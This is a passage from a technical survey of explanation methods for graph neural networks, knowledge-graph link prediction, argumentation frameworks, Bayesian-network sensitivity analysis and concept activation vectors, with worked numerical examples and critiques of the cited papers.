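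The difficulty is the number of walks. If every node has three incoming edges, $3^K$ walks lead to a target after $K$ rounds, or 9 after two rounds and 59,049 after ten. The small road map has only seven walks to t after two rounds, and five of them wait at a node or start somewhere other than s. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) count $M^{K+1}$ sequences for a graph with $M$ nodes when the output depends on every node. With 1,000 nodes and four rounds, that is $10^{15}$, although in a sparse graph most of these sequences do not follow edges and so score zero.

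### Layer-wise relevance propagation on walks

Derivatives in deep networks can be noisy, so Schnake and colleagues replaced them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique from image classification. LRP starts with the output and passes it backwards. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what they contributed. Their method, GNN-LRP, does this along one walk at a time, keeping only the share that goes to the next node on the walk. For a graph convolutional network the rule is

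$$R_{jK\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\; R_{k\dots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w)$$

In this formula, $J$ and $K$ are neighbouring nodes on the walk, $j$ and $k$ are neurons in their vectors, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge, $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is a network weight. $\gamma$ gives positive weights extra influence.

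For example, suppose a neuron receives contributions of 4, 2 and −3 and has a relevance of 3 to pass back. With $\gamma = 0$, the inputs get 4, 2 and −3, the same as gradient times input. With $\gamma = 1$, the positive contributions count double, so the denominator becomes 8 + 4 − 3 = 9 and the shares are 2.67, 1.33 and −1. Both sets add up to 3, but less positive and negative relevance cancels out in the second. This makes the maps cleaner, but the scores no longer equal the derivative of anything the network computes.

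Schnake and colleagues tested explanations by starting from an empty graph and adding nodes in the order given by each explanation. With a good explanation, the network's output should rise quickly, so a higher average output is better. The table gives the averages for a network that distinguishes two kinds of randomly grown graph.

| | Gradient times input | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for nodes | 2.96 | 3.60 |
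| Scores for walks | 3.23 | 3.92 |

GNNExplainer scored 3.81 and a random order scored 1.39. Scoring walks instead of nodes helped, but switching from gradients to LRP helped about twice as much. LRP also made the larger difference in two other networks trained on the same task and in an image classifier. The exception was a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where walks helped more than LRP did, perhaps because a word like "not" matters only in combination with others. GNNExplainer beat GNN-LRP on that network, 20.23 to 20.05, but GNN-LRP did better when the task was to remove nodes while changing the output as little as possible.

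### Searching for the best walk

The original GNN-LRP needs a separate pass through the network for every walk. We can compute a total, such as the relevance of all walks inside a subgraph, without these separate passes. Because multiplication distributes over addition, we can combine relevance at each node, just as the network combines messages. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, an earlier paper from the same group, used this to reduce the amount of computation from exponential to polynomial.

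Finding the single best walk is harder because each node in a GNN holds a vector, and the best continuation from node m depends on which of the vector's numbers the earlier part of the walk affected. If each node held one non-negative number, the best continuation from m would be the same however a walk had reached m, and a search could keep only that one, as the Bellman-Ford algorithm does.

Xiong and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first searches for walks through individual neurons and can find the highest-scoring one exactly. But that walk may not lie on the highest-scoring route between nodes, because a route's score can come from many weak neuron-level walks. The second, AMP-ave, searches approximately for walks between nodes. At each node, it picks the next step by summing relevance over all the numbers in the node's vector. This works well if relevance flows back from those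 numbers in similar proportions.

On molecules, AMP-ave's top ten walks were enough to identify a known cause of mutations, an amino group attached to an aromatic ring. Xiong and colleagues also simulated infections spreading through networks of 1,000 people over four time steps, and trained a network to predict who would be infected. The true chain of infection was among AMP-ave's top five walks in 94.22% of cases. Finding the top walk took 0.137 seconds. They estimate that scoring every walk would take more than $10^{11}$ seconds, or over 3,000 years.

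He, Rafiey and colleagues then proposed what they describe as an exact search. The message-passing graph has no cycles, because every edge leads from one round to the next, and finding the longest path in a directed graph without cycles is a standard problem with a fast solution. Their algorithm starts at the target and works backwards:

1. For each node copy in the previous round, it considers every edge that leads onwards from that copy.
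2. It multiplies the derivatives accumulated after that edge by the derivative across the edge and by the node's activation, which gives a score.
3. It keeps the edge with the highest score, together with the accumulated derivatives, and discards the rest.
4. When it reaches the input features, it picks the node with the highest score and follows the stored edges forward to the target.

The running time is $O\big(K(|V| + |E|)\,T(p)\big)$, where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of nodes and edges, $p$ is the size of the largest vector, and $T(p)$ is the time for one matrix multiplication of that size. The running time therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds $K$ instead of exponentially. The theorem covers any GNN without skip connections, which let a node's vector bypass a round.

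Xiong and colleagues argue that the maximum can't be taken node by node, which conflicts with the claim of exactness, and the example with x, y and z suggests that they are right. When the search reaches m, it keeps q, which scores 6, over p, which scores 5. These scores combine everything that reached m, so they don't measure any single walk. One step further back, x scores 0 and y and z score 3 each, so the search returns a walk worth 3 and misses the one worth 5. This can't happen with two rounds and one target, because each middle node then has only one way to continue. In deeper networks, the algorithm is better described as a fast approximation.

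It still did very well in their experiment, which used random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and the four-layer infection-distance network from the section on gradients. The network made no errors on the test graph. He, Rafiey and colleagues explained only nodes that were at most four steps from an infection and had a single shortest path to it, so that each had one correct answer. Their search recovered 99.07% of the true paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%, both in about eight seconds.

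The comparison put AMP-ave at a disadvantage because it used plain gradients ($\gamma = 0$). Xiong and colleagues had already reported that AMP-ave is inaccurate in that setting and generally good from $\gamma = 0.2$ upwards. The two algorithms are also more alike than the eight-point gap suggests, since both add up a node's numbers only to choose a step and then carry the full vector forward.

The experiment also does not test exactness directly. It checks whether the chosen walk matches the true infection path, but the highest-scoring walk may not match that path. A direct test would compare the chosen walk's score with the scores of all other walks. These graphs are sparse enough to allow this, since the average node has about four incoming edges and so only a few hundred four-step walks lead to it.

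### Chains of facts in a knowledge graph

Chains have a more obvious meaning in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as edges of different types. A fact such as (insulin, treats, diabetes) consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Most knowledge graphs are incomplete, and *link prediction* looks for missing facts by ranking the possible answers to a question like (France, located in, ?). The natural explanation for a predicted fact is a chain of known facts that leads to it.

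Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, designed a GNN called NBFNet around such chains. To judge whether relation $q$ holds between $u$ and $v$, it represents the pair as

$$h_q(u,v) = \bigoplus_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{uv}} \; \bigotimes_{e \in P} w_q(e)$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{uv}$ is the set of paths from $u$ to $v$ and $w_q(e)$ represents an edge, in a way that depends on the question. The operator $\otimes$ combines the edges of a path, and $\oplus$ combines the paths. If $\otimes$ is addition and $\oplus$ is the minimum, the formula gives shortest distances, as on the road map. NBFNet learns its versions of both operators and applies them round by round, like the Bellman-Ford algorithm.

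The number of rounds limits the length of the chains, so varying it shows roughly how long the useful ones are. Zhu and colleagues did this on FB15k-237, a standard benchmark of general knowledge. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which scores a question 1 if the correct answer comes first, ½ if second, and so on, then averages the scores. NBFNet scored 0.345 with two rounds, 0.409 with four, 0.415 with six and 0.416 with eight. Chains of three or four facts therefore helped a good deal, and chains of more than six hardly at all.

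Zhu and colleagues explain a single prediction by defining each path's importance as the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to that path. For the prediction that the comedian Oliver Hardy had US nationality, the top path, with a weight of 0.243, goes from Hardy to Rich Little, who impersonated him, and then to Little's US nationality. The second path, with a weight of 0.224, goes through the ethnic group "Scottish American" and the country where that group lives. These weights are sensitivities, not probabilities or shares of the prediction. The network may well rely on an impersonator's nationality even though it is poor evidence.

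Computing this derivative for every path would take too long, so in practice they add up the importance of the edges in each path and search for the paths with the highest totals. This works in a simplified version of the Hardy example, with one made-up number per fact. Suppose the facts on the impersonation route have strengths 0.6 and 0.5, and those on the ethnicity route have strengths 0.4 and 0.7. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives a score of 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58. The derivative with respect to an edge's mask is 0.30 for each edge on the impersonation route and 0.28 for each edge on the ethnicity route. The totals are 0.60 and 0.56, which rank the routes correctly.

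Adding up edge scores becomes unreliable when routes share a node. In the example with x, y and z, the worthless route x→m→q→t would get 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, while the best route, x→m→p→t, would get only 15. Zhu and colleagues leave a better approximation to future work.

### Removing facts instead of scoring paths

The alternative is to remove facts and see whether the prediction survives. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, measure the effect as a change in rank:

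$$\Psi = R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$$

where $R$ is the position of the predicted answer among all candidates. They define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of facts whose removal worsens this rank the most.

In the simplified Hardy example, suppose the next-best answer, the UK, scores 0.25. Removing a fact from one route leaves the US with 0.28 or 0.30, so it stays in first place and $\Psi$ is 0. Removing one fact from each route lowers the US's score to 0 and drops it to second place, so $\Psi$ is 1. If we removed only one fact at a time, no fact would appear to matter, because the other route would keep the US in first place.

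NBFNet takes the knowledge graph as an input, so removing a fact only requires deleting an edge and running the network again. Many other link predictors learn a vector for every entity and relation during training, then compute scores from those vectors alone. Facts influence these models only through training, so a proper removal test has to retrain the model without the removed facts. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most methods estimate the result.

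They also restrict which facts they consider. Kelpie, a method by Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, combines up to four facts, but all of them must involve the subject of the prediction. It could select the fact that Little impersonated Hardy, but not that Little is American. CRIAGE considers only single facts that have the predicted answer as their object, so it could select Little's nationality but not the impersonation. Each method can therefore find only one of the two facts in a two-step chain.

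Kelpie can also test whether the selected facts are sufficient, by adding them to other entities and checking whether the model makes the same prediction for those entities. If the model predicts that other people are American once they are given an American impersonator, that fact is probably enough by itself.

Lonardi and colleagues criticise studies that compare explanations by their effect alone, because this favours longer explanations. If removing one fact moves an answer from rank 1 to 16 and removing two facts moves it to 31, neither explanation is better in every respect. *GRainsaCK* (2025), a software library for benchmarking explanations of link predictions, addresses the related problem that research groups test their methods in different ways.

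*RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) also examines networks like NBFNet, but looks for a small connected subgraph instead of separate paths. It trains a second network to assign edge masks, and adds a term that rewards edges within reach of a random walk starting from the entities in question. This term encourages the selected edges to form a chain, because the masks on their own could pick out scattered edges.

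NBFNet was trained on large graphs, so its answer on a subgraph of a few facts may be wrong even if they are the right facts. While learning the masks, Kubo and colleagues therefore evaluate subgraphs with a separate network, trained on graphs with edges removed, mostly edges far from the entities in question. They report better results than earlier path-based methods on four knowledge graphs when explanations are limited to a few edges. However, the masks then partly reflect which facts help this substitute network, not only which facts NBFNet used. The method also looks for facts that support the true answer, whatever NBFNet predicted. If NBFNet is wrong about Hardy's nationality, the subgraph will explain the correct answer instead of the mistake.

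## What changes when the rules of the reasoning are written out?

When two explanations of a trained network disagree, one may be wrong about the network, and it can be hard to tell which. Weighted argument graphs and Bayesian networks remove this uncertainty because a person has specified how every node combines its inputs. The measures of influence still disagree on these graphs, even though anyone can recompute the conclusion by hand.

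### The DF-QuAD rule

A weighted graph of attacks and supports is formally called a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*. Every argument $A$ has a base score $\tau(A)$ between 0 and 1, its strength before we take other arguments into account. A combination rule then turns the base scores into final strengths $\sigma(A)$, where 0 means total rejection and 1 means total acceptance.

Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate. It first merges all attackers of $A$ into one number and all supporters into another:

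$$v_a = 1 - \prod_{X \text{ attacks } A} \big(1 - \sigma(X)\big), \qquad v_s = 1 - \prod_{X \text{ supports } A} \big(1 - \sigma(X)\big)$$

A second supporter adds little if the first is already strong. The larger number then decides which way the argument moves:

$$\sigma(A) = \begin{cases} \tau(A) - \tau(A)\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ \tau(A) + \big(1-\tau(A)\big)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_a < v_s \end{cases}$$

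For example, if the supporters outweigh the attackers by 0.5, the argument's strength moves half of the remaining distance towards 1. In a graph without cycles, a single pass from the outermost arguments to the claim computes every strength.

Suppose the claim that a museum opens on Mondays has a base score of 0.5. An old guidebook (0.4) attacks it, while the museum's website (0.8) and a friend's memory of a visit (0.5) support it. Then $v_a = 0.4$ and $v_s = 1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, so the claim's final score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

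### Three measures and three rankings

Yin, Potyka and Toni define an argument's attribution as the derivative of the claim's strength with respect to the argument's base score. The guidebook's attribution is −0.5. The website's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, because the friend's support halves the website's effect. The friend's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10.

Removing each source in turn takes three more calculations. The claim rises to 0.95 without the guidebook, and falls to 0.55 without the website and 0.70 without the friend.

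The third measure, the *Shapley value*, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. The arguments join the graph one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the claim when it joins. Its score is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi(X) = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|!\,(n - |B| - 1)!}{n!}\,\Big(\sigma_{B \cup \{X\}} - \sigma_B\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of arguments apart from the claim, $B$ runs over all sets of them that do not contain $X$, and $\sigma_B$ is the claim's strength when only the arguments in $B$ are present. The website raises the claim's strength by 0.4 if it is added before the friend and by 0.2 if it is added after, which averages to 0.30. The friend raises it by 0.25 if added before the website and by 0.05 if added after, which averages to 0.15. The guidebook lowers it by 0.20 regardless of the order.

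| | Guidebook (attacks, 0.4) | Website (supports, 0.8) | Friend (supports, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Change when removed | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Shapley value | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Gradients rank the guidebook first by size, removal ties it with the website, and Shapley values put the website first. The rankings differ because the methods measure different things, not because of an arithmetic error or a hidden part of the graph. The gradient shows how the result would change if we trusted a source slightly more, regardless of how much we trust it now. Removal shows how the result would change without that source while the others stay. Shapley values divide the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.75 among the three sources.

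The two supporters, the website and the friend, account for the difference between removal and Shapley values. Removing both lowers the claim from 0.75 to 0.30, a drop of 0.45, but removing only the website lowers it by 0.20 and removing only the friend lowers it by 0.05. The remaining 0.20 is their overlap, since either source partly replaces the other. Shapley values split this overlap equally, which raises the website from 0.20 to 0.30 and the friend from 0.05 to 0.15.

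### Can a better measure settle the matter?

Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) tested such measures against desirable properties under five combination rules in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*. Only the gradient always has the right sign for small changes in a base score, only plain removal always does for deletion, and only Shapley values always add up to the claim's total change.

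They also found a graph in which no score could satisfy the first two requirements together. In a slight variation of it, a claim with base score 0.5 has one supporter and two attackers, and these three arguments have base scores of 0. A fourth argument, e, has base score 0.6 and supports all three, so each of them ends at 0.6. The two attackers have a combined strength of 0.84, and the claim falls to 0.38. Deleting e returns the claim to 0.5, so e seems harmful. But raising e to 0.7 lifts the claim to 0.395, because the attackers' combined strength grows by less than the supporter's. A single signed score for e therefore can't be right about both the deletion and the small increase.

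For simpler graphs, the 2023 attribution paper connects the two measures. It states that if only one path leads from an argument to the claim, the argument's base score times its gradient equals the claim's drop when we set that base score to 0. This holds for the museum, where the products are −0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. It also holds for the paper's rumour-check example, a tweet about hostages in a Sydney café and seven replies. Every base score there is 0.5, so each removal effect is half the gradient and the two rankings must agree, unlike in the museum example.

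The stated result is too general, however. For example, a claim with base score 0.2, one attacker at 0.4 and one supporter at 0.8 ends at 0.52. The supporter's gradient is 0.8, and multiplying that by the supporter's score gives 0.64. Setting the supporter to 0 lowers the claim to 0.12, a drop of only 0.40. The two numbers differ because the attacker then outweighs the supporter, so the other half of the DF-QuAD rule applies, and its slope is different unless the claim's base score is 0.5.

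Removal has several meanings here, as it did on the road map. Kampik and colleagues use a chain in which c supports b and b attacks a, with all base scores at 0.5. Argument b ends at 0.75 and a at 0.125. Deleting b raises a by 0.375. Setting b's base score to 0 raises a by only 0.125, because c's support still raises b to 0.5. If we cut c's support first and then delete b, the deletion raises a by 0.25. This last version measures what b contributes without c's support.

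### Scoring the attacks and supports

An argument can help a claim along one path and hurt it along another, but a single score for the argument doesn't show this. In *Explaining Arguments' Strength* (2024), Yin, Potyka and Toni therefore compute Shapley values for the edges, which are the attacks and supports. The method considers every order in which the edges could be added to the graph, and the edge scores again add up to the change from the claim's base score to its final strength. In the museum example, each source has only one edge, so the edge scores are the same as the argument scores.

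Exact Shapley values are slow to compute because they require every subset of edges, whereas gradients take time proportional to the number of arguments. One case study used a graph with 47 edges for the claim that an online transaction is fraudulent. Exact values would have required about 70 trillion subsets per edge, so the study used 1,000 random subsets per edge instead. In experiments, such estimates usually settled after a few hundred samples. The claim's strength fell from 0.5 to about 0.254, although 29 edges counted in its favour and only 18 against it, because a single direct attack, with a score of −0.456, outweighed many weak supports.

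Another case study treats the sum of a route's edge scores as the route's contribution, a mistake also made with chains of edges. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, supplied three arguments about whether children easily learn foreign languages. The argument that children lack cognitive maturity attacks the claim directly, and also indirectly by attacking a supporting argument about immersion. The paper adds the scores of the two edges on the indirect route and reads the total, +0.0884, as a positive contribution. But attacking a supporter cannot help the claim here, and deleting that attack raises the claim's value from about 0.902 to 0.913. The total is positive only because the edge from the immersion argument to the claim also carries that argument's own support.

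Giving edges weights lets us score them with less computation. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes a version of DF-QuAD in which a weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the strength that an argument sends along an edge. These weights act as an edge mask. For the museum, the derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at 1, are −0.20, 0.20 and 0.05. They match the removal effects in size, so even two gradients on the same graph can give different rankings, depending on whether we vary an argument's base score or the weight of its edge.

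### Argument graphs written by language models

Argument graphs have recently become more interesting because language models can write them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to construct the graph for a claim, then a formal rule to reach the decision. *MArgE* (2025) extends this from one model to several, and *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) combines such graphs with arguments that a model extracts from debates.

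In the original system, a claim counts as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. The museum claim has a strength of 0.75, so it counts as true. As with the two routes to Oliver Hardy's nationality, no single removal changes that result, but removing both supporters does.

Freedman and colleagues argue that a person can explain and contest any decision reached in this way. That is true of the step from the graph to the verdict. Someone who thinks the guidebook deserves a score of 0.95 instead of 0.4 can change it and see the claim's score drop below 0.5. But the attribution scores do not explain why the language model chose these arguments or these numbers. In the foreign-language example, GPT-3.5 gave one argument a confidence of 0.9. The Shapley values show how much the conclusion depends on the edges from that argument, but they don't cover the computation inside GPT-3.5 that produced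 the 0.9.

### Why this conclusion and not another?

People often want to know why a system chose one answer over a particular alternative. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) answers this by subtracting an argument's score for the alternative from its score for the chosen answer. If an animal is striped and eats plants, both facts support "zebra", but only the stripes explain why the answer isn't "horse", because horses eat plants too.

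The test case was a small neural network that sorts criminal defendants into low, medium and high risk. Its training labels had been deliberately altered so that it would learn a racial bias. The trained network was then treated as an argument graph, with neurons as arguments and connections as attacks or supports. For one defendant, changing only the race changed the prediction from medium to low. Yet the gradient of "medium" with respect to race was −0.0175, the smallest of all eight input features. The gradient of "medium" minus "low" was 0.2764, the largest. These values imply a gradient of about −0.294 for "low", so race acted almost entirely by making "low" less likely.

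The average rank of race rose from 5.16 to 2.62 across 141 defendants whose predictions changed in the same way. Yin and colleagues selected these defendants because race was known to decide their predictions, so the ordinary gradient, though correct, often missed something important.

### Sensitivity analysis in Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, each node is an uncertain quantity with a table of probabilities that depend on the values of its parents in the graph. *Sensitivity analysis* examines how a conclusion changes when we vary one number in these tables. The other numbers in the same row must change too, because the probabilities in a row must add up to 1. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) uses the common convention of keeping those other numbers in the same proportion to one another. If three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the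 first rises to 0.6, the others shrink to 0.24 and 0.16.

Under this convention, the conclusion always depends on the varied number $x$ in the same simple way:

$$f(x) = \frac{a x + b}{c x + d}$$

The numerator is the probability of the conclusion together with the evidence, and the denominator is the probability of the evidence. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) proves that each is linear in $x$. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012), one inward and one outward pass through a tree built from the network give the constants in these linear functions for every number in the tables. We therefore get the whole curve for each number, whereas a backward pass through a neural network gives only the slope at one point.

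Suppose 1% of people have an infection, and a test is positive for 90% of infected and 10% of healthy people. The probability of infection after a positive test is

$$f(x) = \frac{0.9x}{0.8x + 0.1}$$

where $x$ is the share of infected people. At $x = 0.01$ this is 0.083. The usual summary is the *sensitivity value*, the absolute derivative at the original number, which is 7.72 here. It is 0.76 for the false-positive rate and 0.08 for the detection rate, so the share of infected people seems to matter far more than anything else. But a change of 0.01 doubles that share and hardly affects a detection rate of 0.9. If we multiply each derivative by the number it belongs to, we get 0.077, 0.076 and 0.076, and the three matter almost equally.

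*Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) warns that the sensitivity value may not be enough for larger changes. If the share of infected people were 20%, the derivative would give an impossible probability of 1.55, while the correct answer is 0.69. The formula for $f$ avoids this error but varies only one number at a time. When several vary, products of them appear in the numerator and the denominator, and separate curves no longer describe the combined effect. The methods in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) therefore consider the uncertain numbers together.

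### Which tools still apply?

Derivatives and removal work on both kinds of graph. In a Bayesian network, we can also withdraw a piece of evidence. Without the test result, the probability of infection falls from 0.083 back to 0.01.

Causal tracing also works. In the chain where c supports b and b attacks a, deleting c raises a from 0.125 to 0.25. Restoring b to its original strength of 0.75 then returns a to 0.125, so all of c's influence on a passes through b. This is already clear from the graph, because c has no other path to a. In a graph with several paths, the same operation measures how much influence each intermediate argument carries.

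Concept activation vectors do not apply to DF-QuAD, because an argument there has no hidden activations, just one number with a known meaning. A direction in the vector of all argument strengths would only be a weighted list of named arguments. It is easier to test whether a claim depends on eyewitness evidence by marking the arguments that rely on eyewitnesses and removing them. The risk classifier is an exception, even though it can be written as an argument graph, because its weights come from training and nobody has written down what its 16 hidden neurons mean.

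## How can a concept be tested inside a graph network?

A saliency map can show which atoms raised a molecule's toxicity score, but a chemist still has to notice that those atoms form a ring, and would have to inspect many maps to find out whether the network relies on rings in general. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) allow a more direct test. A CAV can represent "has a ring" as a direction in the network's activation space, and the test measures how the prediction responds to changes in that direction across a whole class of molecules.

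### From examples to a score

Kim and colleagues designed the procedure, called testing with CAVs (TCAV), for image classifiers. It works on a finished network, without retraining:

1. Collect inputs that show the concept, and random inputs for comparison. In some of the original experiments, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Choose a layer, run both sets of inputs through the network, and record the activations.
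3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.
4. For every input in the class of interest, calculate how quickly the class score changes as the activations move in the CAV's direction.
5. Count the fraction of these inputs for which the score rises. This fraction is the TCAV score.
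6. Repeat the procedure with new random inputs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network that maps those activations to the score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ is the CAV for concept $C$.

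For example, suppose a GNN summarises each molecule in two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Molecules with a ring average (3, 1) and molecules without one average (1, 2). If the boundary is perpendicular to the line between these averages, the CAV points along (2, −1), which normalises to (0.89, −0.45). Let the toxicity score be $a_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 - 2)$. For a toxic molecule with $a_2$ below 2, the gradient is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0.89. For one with $a_2$ above 2, the gradient is (1, 3) and the sensitivity is 0.89 − 1.34 = −0.45. If four of five toxic molecules have $a_2$ below 2, the TCAV score is 0.8.

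The score would still be 0.8 if the positive sensitivities were a thousand times smaller, because only their signs count. Step 6 is necessary because any set of examples produces a CAV, even if the examples have nothing in common.

The example used the difference between two averages as the CAV, which is simpler than training a classifier. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same shortcut. Its vector runs from the average of all examples to the average of the concept examples, and it has the same direction as the difference when the two sets are equally large. The paper proves that this direction also agrees with the usual classifier's under strong assumptions, mainly that both sets scatter equally in all directions around their averages. On image networks, the shortcut was 46.4 times faster on average. Speed matters less on graphs, where the vectors often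 contain fewer than a hundred numbers, while those in the tested image networks contain up to a million.

### Choosing examples on a graph

A graph concept can be a motif, a small pattern such as a ring or a nitro group, which a whole graph either contains or lacks. It can also be the role of a single node, such as "lies in a triangle" or "connects two clusters". The CAV for a motif would naturally come from the pooled vector that summarises the whole graph, and the CAV for a role from the vectors of individual nodes.

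Most research on CAVs uses images, and direct applications to GNNs are hard to find. In one, *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) trained a GNN to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The GNN runs five rounds of message passing with 32 numbers per atom, adds up the atoms' vectors, and passes the total through one more layer of 32 numbers. They fitted CAVs at this last layer for four groups of atoms that chemists associate with toxicity, using 500 molecules. They did not use the layers before the sum because a molecule has one vector per atom there, and a linear classifier needs inputs of a fixed length.

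The experiment tested whether the concept detectors gave the same answers after the atoms were renumbered. They did, on 433 test molecules with 50 random renumberings each. This result was almost guaranteed, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The experiment therefore gives no information about whether the mutation prediction depends on the four concepts.

A TCAV score at that layer would not be very informative either. Only a linear step separates the layer from the class scores, so the gradient has the same direction for every molecule. The sensitivity then has the same sign for every molecule, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The summed vector one step earlier would be better, because the ReLU that follows it lets the gradient's direction vary between molecules.

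We can solve the fixed-length problem by treating each atom as a separate example, since every atom has a vector of 32 numbers. The classifier then learns to separate atoms in a ring from other atoms. We should test its accuracy on whole molecules held out from training. Neighbouring atoms exchange messages and end up with similar vectors, so a test on atoms from the training molecules would be too easy.

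A linear classifier's accuracy on its training examples is often no evidence that the network encodes the concept. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a linear classifier separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 image concepts tested, because the activations had many more dimensions than there were examples. A linear classifier can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions, barring special arrangements of the points. With 30 concept graphs, 30 other graphs and vectors of 64 numbers, it would succeed even if the labels were random. Crabbé and van der Schaar had 500 molecules and vectors of 32 numbers, so separation was not guaranteed.

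### Why the counterexamples need matching

A CAV points towards everything that distinguishes the concept examples from the others, including differences we didn't intend. On graphs, the most likely unintended differences are in size and degree (the number of neighbours a node has).

Suppose a network adds up its node vectors to get two numbers, the molecule's atom count and how many of those atoms are in a ring. The ring molecules average 30 atoms with six in a ring, or (30, 6). The random molecules average 15 atoms with none in a ring, or (15, 0). The difference is (15, 6). Scaled to length 1, it gives the CAV (0.93, 0.37), which points mostly toward larger molecules.

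Suppose the network's toxicity score is 0.1 per atom and does not depend on rings. The gradient is (0.1, 0) and the sensitivity is 0.093 for every molecule, so the TCAV score for "has a ring" is 1. The significance test would not detect this error, because every new random set would also contain smaller molecules. If we choose counterexamples that also have 30 atoms, the difference is (0, 6), the CAV is (0, 1), and the sensitivity is correctly 0.

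For single atoms, the counterexamples need to match the concept examples in degree, the number of neighbours each atom has. Every atom in a ring has at least two neighbours, while a hydrogen atom has one. If the counterexamples include many hydrogens, the classifier can do well by learning "has at least two neighbours". Carbon atoms from chains make better counterexamples. Another option is to break the ring in the concept molecules and use the results as counterexamples. This keeps the rest of each molecule nearly the same, but the edited molecules may be chemically impossible, and the network may respond to that instead of the broken ring.

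The choice of counterexamples also affects results on images. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) fitted CAVs for medical concepts in a network that recognises skin cancer. With random images as counterexamples, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where 50% is chance. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Classifiers for simple distractions, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%, so the easiest concept to find in a network is not necessarily the one we care about.

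### Small motifs in large graphs

Suppose the five nodes of a motif each have the value 1 in the CAV's direction, and all other nodes have 0. The strength of the concept in the pooled vector then depends on the type of pooling and the size of the graph:

| Pooling | Graph with 20 nodes | Graph with 200 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

Under mean pooling, a five-node motif makes up 25% of a 20-node graph's average and 2.5% of a 200-node graph's. A classifier trained on 20-node graphs might set its threshold at 0.125, halfway between 0 and 0.25. It would then miss the same motif in the 200-node graph.

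Sum pooling does not solve the problem, because the other nodes' values are never exactly 0. If they vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of √15 ≈ 3.9 in the small graph and √195 ≈ 14.0 in the large one. The motif's contribution of 5 exceeds this noise in the small graph but is well below it in the large one. Mean pooling divides both the contribution and the noise by the number of nodes, so their ratio is the same as under sum pooling. Under maximum pooling, a single large value elsewhere in the graph can hide the motif.

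Looking for small motifs in the node vectors is safer than looking in the pooled vector, which averages them with the rest of the graph. Message passing makes a motif a little easier to detect after pooling, because it spreads information about the motif to nearby nodes, which then also contribute to the average.

### From the concept back to nodes and edges

A TCAV score describes a whole class, but we may also want to know where in a particular graph the concept mattered. For a CAV fitted to node vectors, the directional derivative can be calculated at each node separately:

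$$S_u = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_u} \cdot v_C$$

where $y$ is the class score and $h_u$ is the vector of node $u$.

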